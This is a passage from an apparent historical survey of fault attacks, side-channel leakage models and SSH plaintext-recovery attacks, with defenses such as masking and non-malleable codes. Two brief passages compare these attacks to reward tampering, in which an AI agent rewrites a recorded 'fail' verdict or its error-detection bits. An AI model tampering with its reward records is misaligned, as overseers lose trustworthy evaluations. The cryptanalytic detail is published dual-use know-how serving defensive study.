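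The attacker then picks one S-box that the flip affected and tries all 64 values of the six key bits that enter it. Only some of these values would produce the observed difference from the observed inputs. Further faults rule out more values until one is left. As in differential power analysis, the attacker finds the key in small pieces and does not need to know what the device encrypted.

Anderson and Kuhn, in *Improved Differential Fault Analysis*, soon reduced the number of ciphertexts needed to fewer than ten. They regarded the earlier attacks as theoretical and chose a kind of error that attackers had already produced in real smart cards. In 2001, Boneh and colleagues still called their own attacks theoretical and knew of no published physical experiments with them.

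### Checking the result before release

The simplest defense is for the device to check each result before releasing it. In the example, the device would cube 18, get 2 instead of 7, and return an error message. The attacker would never see the faulty signature, which the formula needs.

Checking the signature takes little computation when the public exponent is small, such as 3. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) lists three objections to the check. The device may not have the public exponent, because some key formats leave it out. If the public exponent is as long as the private exponent d, checking can double the computing time. Finally, an attacker able to cause two faults could corrupt one half of the signature with the first and disable the check with the second.

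Shamir found a check that needs less computation. The device picks a small extra prime, say 3, and computes modulo 15 and 33 instead of 5 and 11. For the message 7, the correct results are 13 and 28. Both come from 7^27, so they must leave the same remainder when divided by 3, and both leave 1. If an error turns 28 into 29, the remainder becomes 2 and the device stops. An error that turns 28 into 7 would go undetected, because 7 also leaves 1, and the device would release the faulty signature 18. With a 32-bit prime instead of 3, a random error goes undetected only about once in several billion times.

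Shamir's check covers the two exponentiations but not the step that combines them. In *Fault Attacks on RSA with CRT* (2003), Aumüller, Bier and colleagues proposed a version that also checks the combination. Rauzy and Guilley used a program to work through the possible faults and found many that broke Shamir's version, but no single fault that broke the 2003 version.

Even a check that catches every wrong output can leak the secret key. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, describe an attack that uses only whether the device still answers correctly after a fault. Aranha, Orlandi and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Hedged Fiat–Shamir Signatures under Fault Attacks*, give a simple case in which the attacker forces one bit of the secret key to 0 while the device signs. If the bit was already 0, the signature is valid, but if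 it was 1, the signature is wrong and a device that checks it returns an error. The attacker learns the bit either way and can move on to the next one.

A defense against timing attacks can help this attacker. Suppose a device performs every multiplication in square-and-multiply and discards the result when the exponent bit is 0. An error during a multiplication then corrupts the signature only if the bit is 1, so the error message reveals the bit that the extra multiplications were supposed to hide.

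Designers also tried to prove their defenses secure. Wagner broke one such design in *Cryptanalysis of a provably secure CRT-RSA algorithm* (2004), with a fault attack he called simple and practical. Blömer and Otto, who had helped design it, replied in *Wagner's Attack on a Secure CRT-RSA Algorithm Reconsidered* (2006) that his attack contained a flaw. They accepted that some kinds of fault broke the scheme, but not that random faults did, and they considered random faults the most realistic. Such a proof depends on which errors it assumes the attacker can cause.

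Outside smart cards, few programmers added any check. According to *Open to a fault* (Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues, 2022), almost no TLS implementation checked its RSA signatures until 2015, when Florian Weimer reported recovering private keys from invalid signatures he had found by scanning the internet. Sullivan and colleagues recorded 5.8 billion attempts to open TLS connections on two university networks. Among 2.7 billion server signatures, they found nearly 2,000 invalid ones and used them to compute three private keys of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Those keys had protected more than a million of the recorded connections. Scans of servers from 2015 to 2022 yielded another 127 keys.

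The errors apparently came from failing hardware, so an attacker didn't have to cause them, and reading the traffic left no trace on the servers. All the open-source libraries that Sullivan and colleagues inspected now had defenses, but some proprietary software apparently did not. The newer TLS 1.3 encrypts the signatures and uses PSS, which adds a random seed so that the attacker can't know exactly which number the device signed. In *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices* (2023), Ryan, He and colleagues found hundreds more exposed keys in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers.

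### Deterministic signatures and a new weakness

Some signature schemes need a fresh secret random number for every signature, and a signer who uses the same number for two messages reveals the private key. Kudelski Security's *How to defeat Ed25519 and EdDSA using faults* (2017) gives two examples. Hackers recovered a private key for the PlayStation 3 because Sony did not randomize its signatures properly. In 2013, thieves took more than 59 bitcoins from Android wallets whose random number generators were weak.

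Cryptographers responded with deterministic signatures. The signer computes the secret number by hashing the message together with part of the secret key, so different messages get different numbers and no random number generator can fail during signing. The widely used scheme Ed25519 works this way. The main part of its signature is

S = r + h·a mod ℓ,

where a is the secret signing key, r is the secret number for this message, h is a hash that anyone can compute, and ℓ is a fixed prime. An attacker who sees one signature has one equation with two unknowns, r and a.

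But a deterministic signer uses the same r whenever it signs the same message. The attacker asks for the signature twice and causes an error in the calculation of h the second time, which gives S' = r + h'·a. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r, so a = (S − S') / (h − h') modulo ℓ.

With the toy values ℓ = 13, a = 4, r = 5 and h = 3, the correct S is 17 mod 13, or 4. If an error changes h to 6, S' is 29 mod 13, or 3. The attacker divides the difference in S, 4 − 3 = 1, by the difference in h, 3 − 6 = −3, modulo 13. The result is the secret key, 4, because −3 times 4 is −12, which is 1 modulo 13. A signer who picked a new random r each time would not be vulnerable to this subtraction.

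Kudelski Security's researchers ran the attack on an Arduino Nano, a small hobbyist circuit board. They did not know the faulty hash, but the error had changed only one byte of it, so they could try every possibility. One faulty signature and one correct one were enough to recover a. A forger does not need the rest of the secret key, because it is used only to compute r, and the verifier cannot tell when r has been replaced with a random number.

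Poddebniak, Somorovsky and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Deterministic Signature Schemes using Fault Attacks*, described similar attacks using Rowhammer, a way for software to flip bits in a computer's memory. They found that TLS, SSH and the network protocol IPsec were not vulnerable, presumably because each connection signs a different message.

Hedged signatures combine both approaches by hashing the secret key, the message and a fresh random value to get r. Signing the same message twice normally gives unrelated values of r, and if the random number generator fails, the scheme is still no less secure than a deterministic one. Aranha and colleagues considered eleven places where an attacker might flip one bit during signing, and proved that hedging protects six of them. An attacker can still break the scheme by, for example, altering the inputs to the hash so that two signatures share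 the same r. Hedging was never worse than deterministic signing against the faults they studied. They also thought that deterministic signatures had probably improved security overall, since causing faults is harder than exploiting bad randomness.

Designers still have to make this choice. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware signing device, notes that the quantum-resistant signature standard ML-DSA allows both hedged and deterministic signing. *From if to Oops* (2026) argues that a fault-protected implementation of CSIDH, a quantum-resistant key exchange method, must not be deterministic, because an attacker could then choose which step to target. A fault in deterministic CSIDH can produce a wrong result that looks valid and that the device cannot easily detect. The paper proposes randomizing the order of the steps.

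### Observing a computation and altering it

When an attacker measures time or power, the device still runs the algorithm in the proof and returns correct signatures, but the attacker also gets extra information from the measurements. A fault makes the device briefly run a different algorithm, which the proof does not cover.

The two attacks need different defenses. Blinding prevents a timing attacker from predicting the intermediate results, but it does not stop the attack on RSA's two halves. If an error occurs in one half while the device works on the blinded number, dividing out the random factor still leaves a signature that is right modulo one prime and wrong modulo the other. Checking the signature detects this error but does not stop a timing attack, because the signature is correct in that case.

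Some attacks combine faults with observation. Yen and Joye's attacker alters the computation to see whether the answer changes, while someone reading TLS traffic can wait for the hardware to fail on its own.

Reward tampering is closer to altering a computation than to observing it, since an agent that changes a recorded verdict alters the process that produces its reward. The attack on Fiat–Shamir is a close parallel because the device correctly uses a stored number that contains an error, much as a training program may correctly process a record that the agent has changed. Boneh and colleagues pointed out that checking the calculation does not protect against this attack, and recommended protecting the memory with error-detection bits.

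A fault attacker uses the wrong output to learn the key, whereas an agent that tampers with its reward benefits from the wrong output directly. Error-detection bits are designed to catch accidental changes, and an agent that can rewrite the record may be able to rewrite those bits to match.

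## 1999–2012: Proofs that allow for leakage and faults

Engineers designed the first defenses against power analysis without proving them secure, and attackers broke some of them. Theorists responded with leakage models, which formally define what an attacker may observe about a computation beyond its output, and designed schemes that stay secure even if the attacker observes everything the model allows. Other models let the attacker alter the computation. A theorem in either kind of model applies to a real device only if the attacker can observe and alter no more than the model allows.

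### Splitting a bit into random shares

Several research groups proposed masking around 1999. To mask a secret bit x, a device splits it into two shares, a random bit a and a second bit b = a XOR x. (The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.) The XOR of the two shares is x.

| Secret x | Share a | Share b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

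An attacker who reads only the wire carrying a, or only the wire carrying b, sees 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever x is. Reading both wires lets the attacker XOR the two values and get x.

Masking defeats the basic form of differential power analysis, in which the attacker sorts traces by a predicted bit. The masked device holds that bit only as two shares that change randomly from run to run, so the attacker has to combine measurements of both.

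The device also has to compute with the shares without ever joining them. To apply NOT to x, it flips one share. To XOR two masked bits, it XORs their shares pairwise. AND is harder. If x has shares x1 and x2, and y has shares y1 and y2, then

x AND y = x1y1 XOR x1y2 XOR x2y1 XOR x2y2.

A device that started by combining x1y1 with x1y2 would put the value of x1 AND y on a single wire. Whenever that wire carried a 1, an attacker reading it would know that y is 1. The device therefore picks a fresh random bit r and computes the two shares of the result in this order:

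z1 = x1y1 XOR r

z2 = ((r XOR x1y2) XOR x2y1) XOR x2y2.

Every partial sum now includes r and looks random, and r cancels out when z1 and z2 are combined.

### Reading t wires

*Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) extended this idea to any circuit and any number of shares. Its attacker chooses the inputs, sees the outputs, and can read up to t wires inside the chip during each clock cycle, for example with metal needles. The attacker can move the needles between cycles but is too slow to move them within one.

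The circuit is defined as secure if a simulator, a program that sees only the circuit's inputs and outputs, can produce fake wire readings with exactly the same probabilities as the real ones. An attacker who probes the wires then learns nothing that they couldn't learn by running the simulator.

The simulator also repairs the full-domain-hash proof. The inverter in that proof does not have the secret exponent, so it cannot by itself produce the wire readings that a leaking signer would reveal. If the signer's circuit meets the new definition, the simulator can supply those readings, and the original reduction then holds for a forger who reads t wires.

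Ishai and colleagues showed how to turn any circuit of n gates into one that computes the same function and is secure against t needles. The new circuit's size grows at most in proportion to nt². It splits each bit into 2t + 1 shares. To fake the reading from one needle, the simulator needs the input shares in at most two positions, such as the third and fifth. For t needles, it needs at most 2t positions, which leaves at least one share of every bit unused. Any 2t shares of a bit are random bits, so the simulator can generate them without knowing the bit.

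For t = 5, each bit has 11 shares. Each AND gate becomes 121 AND gates and 220 XOR gates, and uses 55 random bits. A key that stays in memory between cycles needs more protection, because the attacker can read t of its shares at the end of one cycle and t different ones at the start of the next. The circuit therefore stores the key with enough shares to withstand 2t readings, and re-randomizes the shares every cycle.

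This approach is attractive mainly because the designer does not have to know how information will escape. Capacitors can smooth a chip's power use and shielding can block radio waves, but each works only against the leak it was designed for. Ishai and colleagues needed to predict only how much would leak, and they thought it prudent to assume attackers would find new channels. They could not allow the attacker to read every wire, because an earlier impossibility result about disguising programs rules out a general defense against such an attacker.

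Limiting the number of wires an attacker could read made sense for attacks with needles, since a probing station with five needles costs considerably more than one with a single needle. The limit suited power analysis less well, because power analysis picks up a little information about every wire at once.

The quadratic overhead has been hard to avoid in practice. The 2003 paper also proposed hiding the useful values among many dummy wires. Coron and Spignoli's *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* improved this method so that its running time grows linearly with t, but its AES implementation outperforms masking only when t is at least 6,000.

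### Five axioms about physical leakage

Micali and Reyzin, whose model also appeared in 2003, wanted a theory that covered any physical measurement an attacker might choose. They based it on five informal axioms.

| Axiom | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Computation, and only computation, leaks information | Leaks from stored data that the device is not using |
| The same computation leaks different information on different computers | Working out the leakage from the algorithm alone |
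| The leakage depends on the chosen measurement | A fixed list of leaks, or an attacker who measures everything at once |
| Leakage is local | A component whose leakage depends on what ran before or after it |
| An efficient program could compute the leaked information from the device's internal state | A measurement that solves a hard problem for the attacker, such as factoring |

Micali and Reyzin found that some basic theorems of cryptography no longer held under these axioms. One of them concerns pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long sequence of bits. Cryptographers define a good generator in two ways. Its output is unpredictable if nobody who has seen the bits so far can guess the next one much better than by tossing a coin, and indistinguishable if nobody can tell the whole sequence from truly random bits. Andrew Yao had proved in 1982 that the two definitions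 are equivalent.

Suppose a device leaks each output bit while computing it. The sequence can still be unpredictable, because the attacker has to guess each bit before the device starts computing it. But an attacker who recorded the leaks can distinguish the sequence from random bits by comparing it with the recording. Being distinguishable matters if the device encrypts a message by XORing it with the sequence, since a leaked bit then reveals a bit of the message.

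The first axiom was especially useful to designers because it gave them a safe place to keep secrets. In 2008 Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak designed a cipher that uses only part of its secret state at each step. Under the axiom, only the part in use can leak, so the cipher can use the idle part to refresh it. The cipher stays secure even if the attacker collects an unlimited amount of information over the life of the device, as long as each step leaks only a little.

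### Keys in a computer that is switched off

Also in 2008, an experiment contradicted the first axiom by showing that a computer's main memory can keep data after the power goes off. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, which the machine has to renew many times a second, and most security experts had assumed that the contents vanished almost immediately without power. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. The memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, but others still held some data after a minute.

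Unpowered memory chips lose data more slowly when they are cold. Halderman and colleagues cooled chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. After ten minutes without power, typically fewer than 1 percent of the bits had changed. After an hour without power in liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent had changed.

An attacker who steals a running laptop can therefore cut the power, restart the machine with a tiny program that copies the memory, and search the copy for keys. If the laptop is set to erase its memory at startup, the attacker can move the memory chips to another computer. The attack worked even on a laptop with a locked screen, and it defeated the disk encryption programs BitLocker, TrueCrypt and FileVault.

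Halderman and colleagues could also repair damaged keys. Encryption programs often save time by storing values calculated from the key, and an attacker can use these values to correct errors in it. Even after 10 percent of the bits had changed, the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit AES key within a few seconds.

Physicists had known about the effect for decades. In a 1978 experiment, a memory chip in liquid nitrogen kept its data for a week. Akavia, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan pointed out in *Simultaneous Hardcore Bits and Cryptography Against Memory Attacks* that the attack broke the basic premise of Micali and Reyzin's model, that only computation leaks information. The stolen computer leaked its keys while it was computing nothing. A cipher that relies on idle memory staying secret has no protection against this attack.

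### Limiting how much leaks

Akavia and colleagues dropped the first axiom and limited the amount of leakage instead. If the secret key is N bits long, the attacker may choose any functions of the key and learn their outputs, as long as the outputs total fewer than N bits by some margin. A function could return every second bit of the key, or compute something complicated from all of it. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who could learn N bits could choose a function that returns the whole key.

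RSA does badly in this model because an attacker who learns half the bits of one secret prime can compute the rest, as in the attack on OpenSSL. Akavia and colleagues proved that an encryption scheme published by Oded Regev in 2005 does much better, without a longer key or a more complicated algorithm.

Regev's secret key is a list s of n numbers. The public key consists of many equations about s, each with a small random error. For example, if s = (3, 5), an equation might use the coefficients 2 and 4. The exact answer is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which is 0 modulo 13, but the public key might give 1. The hardness assumption is that nobody can find s from such equations when n is large.

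A leak of limited length still leaves many possible values of s. Akavia and colleagues showed that the equations can hide a shorter list, made by mixing the entries of s together, and that this list looks completely random even to someone who has the leaked bits. Breaking the scheme with the leak is therefore about as hard as solving the original problem for a shorter list. If the attacker chooses the leakage function before seeing the public key, all but k bits of the secret key may leak, as long as the problem is still hard for a list of length roughly k / log n. If the attacker chooses it afterward, the proof allows a smaller share of the secret key to leak.

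Any scheme with a good safety margin can survive a very small leak. An attacker without the ℓ leaked bits could guess them correctly with probability 1/2^ℓ, so a leak of ten bits raises a forger's chance of success at most 1,024-fold. Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, in *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions*, later showed how to turn any ordinary public-key encryption scheme into one that tolerates larger leaks. The owner generates many pairs of secret keys, keeps one at random from each pair and discards the other. The public information does not reveal which keys the owner kept, so the attacker stays uncertain about them even after a leak. The resulting secret key is very long, and only a small fraction of it can safely leak.

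In the bounded retrieval model, which Alwen, Dodis and Wichs survey in *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, the key is deliberately long, sometimes many gigabytes, so that someone who breaks into the computer cannot easily download it all. The encryption program reads only a small part of the key at a time.

### Changing the key while it leaks

A lifetime limit on leakage suits a stolen laptop, which the attacker copies once. It suits a smart card less well, because an attacker who learns one bit from each signature will eventually exceed any limit. The owner could create new keys regularly, but would have to distribute a new public key each time.

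In 2010 two groups solved this by designing schemes in which a single public key has many matching secret keys. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, gives signature schemes in which the device periodically uses fresh random numbers to replace its secret key with another matching one, without having to tell anyone else. The schemes remain secure even if an attacker learns up to about a half or a third of each key, depending on the hardness assumption, over any number of periods.

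The usual argument for security under bounded leakage relies on the attacker staying uncertain about the key, so it fails when total leakage is unlimited. Dodis and colleagues instead based their argument on two kinds of secret key, "good" and "bad". Both pass verification, and someone who sees only the permitted leakage cannot tell them apart. The device uses good keys. An attacker who could produce a valid key would have to produce a good one, because making bad keys requires a secret that the device does not hold.

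The proof then replaces the device's good keys with bad ones, one period at a time. The attacker doesn't notice the change, so they keep producing good keys at the same rate. By the end, the attacker has received leakage only from bad keys and still produces a good one, which the hardness assumption rules out. Dodis and colleagues therefore only had to analyze leakage from one period at a time.

Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues did the same for public-key encryption in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*. One of their schemes tolerates leakage of almost half the secret memory in each period. Another tolerates leakage of almost all of it, but relies on a less standard hardness assumption. In both, only a few bits may leak while the device is changing keys.

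Brakerski and colleagues also assume that the device can completely erase each old key. Otherwise, an attacker could collect the first key a few bits at a time. Overwriting a key is more reliable than cutting the power and waiting for it to fade, but complete erasure is still a physical assumption about memory, which had recently been found to hold data without power for longer than expected.

### Attackers who change the memory or the wires

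Leakage models do not cover faults such as the error that exposes an RSA signer's prime factors. In 2004, Rosario Gennaro and colleagues proposed the first general model of tampering, which they called algorithmic tamper-proof security. Their attacker can apply any efficiently computable function to the device's memory but cannot tamper with its circuits. The manufacturer signs the memory's contents, and the device checks the signature before using the contents.

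As in Yen and Joye's attack, the check can leak bits of the memory, because the attacker sees whether the device still works after each change. The device can limit this leakage by destroying its data after a failed check. The device cannot update its own memory, because it does not have the manufacturer's signing key.

*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) dropped the assumption of a protected circuit. The attacker in its model can force any wire to 0 or 1, or flip its value, and the changes can be permanent. A signature check is useless against this attacker, who can force the wire carrying the result to "Correct". Encoding the result randomly does not help by itself, because the attacker can first force the random bits to 0.

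Ishai and colleagues therefore spread the check over the whole circuit. In the simplest version, which deals with wires forced to 0, each masked bit travels on two wires, as 01 or 10. An attacker who forces one wire to 0 does not know whether it already carried a 0. If it carried a 1, the pair becomes 00, which is invalid, and the gates pass this invalid value on until it has wiped the memory. The attacker may avoid this once by choosing a wire that already carries a 0, but masking ensures that this reveals nothing useful. This version allows any number of faults. If the attacker can also force wires to 1 or flip them, the proof holds only for a limited number of new faults in each clock cycle.

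Four years later, Dziembowski, Pietrzak and Wichs (2010), in *Non-Malleable Codes*, returned to memory tampering and found a way to protect memory without a signature. The device stores its secret in encoded form and decodes it before each use. If the attacker can overwrite the whole memory with a valid encoding of some other value, an error-correcting code can't recover the original secret, and an error-detecting code can't detect the change.

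A non-malleable code gives the weaker guarantee that, after tampering, the device decodes either the original secret or something unrelated to it. An attacker can still replace a signing key with an unrelated one and make the device sign with it, but learns nothing about the original key. The code prevents the attacker from changing the key slightly and comparing signatures, which might reveal something about the original.

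Dziembowski and colleagues built an efficient code that resists an attacker who can keep, flip or overwrite each bit, but cannot make the change to one bit depend on another. No code can resist every tampering function, because an attacker could decode the secret, flip its last bit and encode the result again. That attack depends on the code, however, and Dziembowski and colleagues also proved that for any sufficiently limited set of tampering functions, some non-malleable code exists.

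| Model | What the attacker may change | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues, 2004 | Memory, by any efficient function | All circuits |
| Ishai and colleagues, 2006 | Any wire or memory cell, by forcing or flipping it | Nothing, but faults per cycle are limited unless they only force wires to 0 |
| Dziembowski and colleagues, 2010 | Memory, by a limited set of functions | All circuits |

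The original 2010 model also assumes that the memory does not leak. In *Cryptography with Tamperable and Leaky Memory*, Kalai, Kanukurthi and Sahai studied attackers who can both read and alter the memory.

These defenses protect secrets, which is not enough to prevent reward tampering. A non-malleable code, for example, would still let an agent replace a recorded verdict of "fail" with a valid encoding of "pass".

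### Do real devices fit the models?

Kalai and Reyzin's 2019 paper, *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography*, describes schemes that provably defend against some side-channel attacks. Hazay and colleagues, who worked on such proofs, called it debatable whether the proofs apply to actual chips.

Bounded leakage is hard to reconcile with a power trace. A trace of 5,000 points with eight bits each is 40,000 bits long, far longer than most keys. Most of those bits are noise or repetition, so a theorist can instead require that the attacker remain sufficiently uncertain about the key, and several of the proofs still work. But an engineer then has to establish how uncertain every possible attacker would be, which no instrument can measure. The models also overestimate the attacker by allowing access to functions of the key that no physical measurement would ever produce.

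In 2013, Standaert, Pereira and Yu argued that hardware engineers would find the bounded-leakage requirements hard to fulfil, and proposed an assumption that a laboratory could test instead. They assumed that someone who has the device but not its key can produce fake traces that nobody can tell from real ones, and suggested making the fakes by joining pieces of two real traces. A year later, Jake Longo and colleagues tested this method and could identify the fakes by inconsistencies where the pieces met.

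The same objection had a better answer in the case of masking. In 1999, Suresh Chari and colleagues had already studied an attacker who gets a noisy reading of every share. Suppose the attacker can guess each share correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2. If the guesses are independent and the secret is split into k shares, the attacker guesses the secret correctly with probability (1 + ε^k)/2.

With ε = 0.1, the attacker is right 55 percent of the time about an unmasked bit, 50.5 percent with two shares, and 50.05 percent with three. The number of traces the attacker needs grows from on the order of a hundred to ten thousand and then a million. Each added share multiplies the attacker's work but adds only a constant amount to the defender's. The device has to be noisy, though, because with ε = 0.9 the attacker is still right about 86 percent of the time with three shares.

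This calculation covers only a stored bit. In 2013 Emmanuel Prouff and Matthieu Rivain extended the analysis to a whole masked computation. The next year, Alexandre Duc, Stefan Dziembowski and Sebastian Faust proved that sufficiently noisy readings of every wire are no more useful to an attacker than exact readings of a few wires picked at random. With enough shares, those few wires almost never include all the shares of a bit. The 2003 theorem therefore covers power analysis as well as probing with needles, if there is enough noise and the wires leak independently.

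Independence is the weak point. The theorem treats each wire as carrying one value per clock cycle, but signals in a real chip arrive at slightly different times, and a gate's output may switch several times before it settles. These extra switches are called glitches. In the masked AND above, suppose that r and x2y1 arrive late and their wires carry 0 until they do. The wire for z2 briefly carries x1y2 XOR x2y2, which equals x AND y2. If it is 1, x is 1. An attacker can therefore learn something about x from one needle, or one spot on a power trace, even though the circuit diagram is provably secure. In 2005 Stefan Mangard, Norbert Pramstaller and Elisabeth Oswald used glitches to break masked AES hardware.

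Software on an ordinary processor has a similar problem. If a program overwrites share a with share b in the same storage location, the power use depends on whether the bit changes. The bit changes exactly when a XOR b is 1, so the attacker learns x. This also violates Micali and Reyzin's fourth axiom, because the leakage depends on what the location held before.

Designers can stop glitches from spreading by putting registers, which hold a value until the next clock cycle, between parts of the circuit. In 2006, Svetla Nikova, Christian Rechberger and Vincent Rijmen proposed that each part should also lack at least one share of every input, so that it cannot combine all the shares no matter how its signals are delayed. This design needs more shares, more chip area and often more clock cycles.

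In 2018 Faust and colleagues extended the probing model to include physical effects in hardware. In their robust probing model, a probe on a wire reads every value that feeds into it since the last register, which accounts for glitches. It can also read a register's old and new values together, to account for overwriting, or the values on neighboring wires, to account for electrical interference. A proof in this model covers these effects as long as the designer has listed the ones that occur in the device.

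Researchers are still closing the gap between the models. The 2014 reduction required more noise for circuits that handle larger values, by a factor of 256 for the bytes in AES. Gianluca Brian, Dziembowski and Faust found a way to avoid this factor in 2024. In 2025 Sonia Belaïd, Rivain and Mélissa Rossi applied proofs based on randomly leaking wires to Raccoon, a quantum-resistant signature scheme designed to be easy to mask. An engineer who relies on any of these proofs still has to measure the noise on the finished chip and check that the shares leak separately.

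## 2001–2013: Secure-channel proofs and the errors and delays they left out

Leakage models mostly describe devices that an attacker can hold. On a network, anyone watching a connection can see the receiver send an error, close the connection or wait. Cryptographers proved encryption methods secure for the remote-login protocol SSH and for TLS, but attackers then read parts of encrypted messages by altering them and watching how the receiver reacted.

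### The 2002 proof for SSH

An SSH packet starts with a 4-byte length field, followed by a byte that gives the amount of padding, the message, and the random padding. The sender encrypts all of this and appends a tag called a message authentication code (MAC), computed from the unencrypted packet, a secret key and a sequence number that counts packets. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the packet if the tags don't match. SSH's designers encrypted the length field to make it harder for eavesdroppers to tell where packets begin and end.

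Most SSH programs used a block cipher in cipher block chaining (CBC) mode. In this mode, the sender XORs each block of the message with the previous ciphertext block and then applies the cipher. The first block of a packet uses the last ciphertext block of the previous packet. In 2002 Wei Dai pointed out that an attacker who sees that block before the sender encrypts the next packet can choose messages that reveal which of two possible messages the sender encrypted.

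*Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2004), first presented in 2002, proposed several small repairs to SSH's encryption and proved the repaired versions secure. Its proofs use a game in which the attacker submits pairs of messages, and the sender encrypts either the left message of every pair or the right one. The attacker can also submit ciphertexts to the receiver, and wins by working out which side the sender chose. One repaired version starts each packet with a fresh random block, and another replaces CBC with counter mode. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told programmers that SSH encryption with the draft's modifications "will provably resist" chosen-ciphertext attacks.

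### Counting bytes until the error

An SSH receiver cannot check the tag until the whole packet has arrived, and it must decrypt the length field to know how long the packet is. It therefore decrypts the first block immediately and acts on the length before verifying it. Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009) exploited this in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*.

1. The attacker records an encrypted block from the connection, along with the block before it.
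2. The attacker sends the recorded block again as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and reads the first 32 bits as a length.
3. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time. When the server has as many bytes as it expects, it checks the tag, finds it wrong, and closes the connection with an error.
4. The number of bytes sent reveals the length, and so the first 32 bits of the decrypted block. From these the attacker computes 32 bits of the original message.

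Suppose the length field had only four bits and the server stopped waiting after 5 bytes, so it must have read 0101. If the ciphertext block just before the new packet began with 1010, the cipher's output began with 0101 XOR 1010, which is 1111. If the recorded block originally followed one that began with 0110, the original message began with 1111 XOR 0110, which is 1001.

The attack would work every time on a server that accepted any length, but the attacker would have to send about two gigabytes on average. OpenSSH rejected lengths above 2^18 bytes, and then rejected packets that did not fill a whole number of blocks. These checks made the attack much less likely to succeed, but OpenSSH responded differently depending on which check a packet failed.

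| What the attacker sees | What it means | Bits recovered | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate error message | The length is out of range | None | Nearly always |
| A closed connection with no message | The length is in range but does not fit the blocks | 14 | About 2^-14 |
| A wait for more data, then an error | The length passed both checks | 32 | About 2^-18 |

The attack recovers 14 bits once in 2^14 tries, the same rate as blind guessing, but the attacker, unlike a guesser, knows which tries succeeded. For 32 bits, the attacker's odds are 16,384 times better than a guesser's. Each attempt uses up a connection, so the attack is useful only against a program that reconnects automatically and sends the same secret in the same place each time.

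Albrecht and colleagues tested the attack on OpenSSH 4.7. To save time, they first altered the server so that about one length in four passed the range check, and recovered 32 bits reliably. On the unaltered server, they recovered 14 bits several times but did not recover 32 bits in the time they had.

### The event missing from the proof

In the 2002 model, the receiver takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol. The model has no length field. The attacker cannot send part of a packet, so it cannot observe how much data the receiver reads before responding.

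The attack also works on the repaired version that starts each packet with a random block, even though that version had a security proof. Giving every failure the same error message would not prevent it. The attacker submits two messages that differ in their second block, which begins with a length of zero in one and an acceptable length in the other. After receiving the encryption of one of them, the attacker sends the encrypted blocks back so that the server reads the second block as the start of a packet. The attacker can then identify the encrypted message by whether the server closes the connection or waits. The attack always succeeds and needs only one connection.

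Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, wrote that the attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis. The theorem is still true of the receiver it describes, but no SSH program could work like that receiver, because the length field is encrypted. The proof left out this field even though, unlike the delays Kocher measured, it was in the published standard.

### OpenSSH's fix and the delay that remained

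A British government agency announced the attack in November 2008, before the details were public. OpenSSH's developers complained in an advisory that the report lacked the technical detail needed to assess its impact. They first made the two length checks fail in the same way, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one.

OpenSSH 5.2 preferred counter mode to CBC. If a CBC packet failed any check, the server kept reading until 2^18 bytes had arrived and then disconnected, so an attacker could learn nothing by counting bytes.

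The delay before the disconnection still revealed whether the server had accepted the length. In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues (2016) found that the server computed one tag if the length was unacceptable and two if it was acceptable. On their test machine, this took about 880 microseconds with one tag and 1,500 with two. They took these timings on the server itself, but attackers had already measured much smaller differences over networks. Their attack uses the difference to recover 18 bits of plaintext with a probability of about 2^-19 per connection. OpenSSH 7.3 made the two times roughly equal.

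Many servers never received even the first fix. In 2009, OpenSSH and its derivatives made up more than 80 percent of SSH implementations on the internet, though that figure is not limited to vulnerable servers. In late 2015, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues scanned about 17 million servers and found 130,980 running OpenSSH that were still vulnerable to the 2009 attack, and 886,449 running Dropbear, a smaller program, that were vulnerable to a variant of it. Together these were about 6 percent of the servers scanned. Roughly 20,000 more OpenSSH servers were vulnerable to the timing attack.

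### Proofs for messages that arrive in pieces

Counter mode resisted the 2009 attack, but the 2002 proof did not cover attacks of this kind. Paterson and Watson supplied a proof that did. In their model, the attacker can add any number of bytes at a time to the receiver's buffer. Once the first block is complete, the receiver decrypts it and works out how much more data it needs. After each addition, the attacker gets back nothing, a message, or one of three distinct errors, for a bad length, a wrong tag or a badly formed packet. The attacker therefore sees everything that the 2009 attack used, including the lack of a response while the server waits for more data.

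In counter mode, the sender encrypts a running counter and XORs the result with the message. A ciphertext block therefore decrypts differently at each position in the stream, and a block sent again later produces a length unrelated to the original message. Paterson and Watson proved this version of SSH secure for up to 2^32 packets if the block cipher and the tag function behave like random functions and nobody can forge tags. They had to include OpenSSH's particular length checks in the model, so the theorem applies only to programs that behave like OpenSSH.

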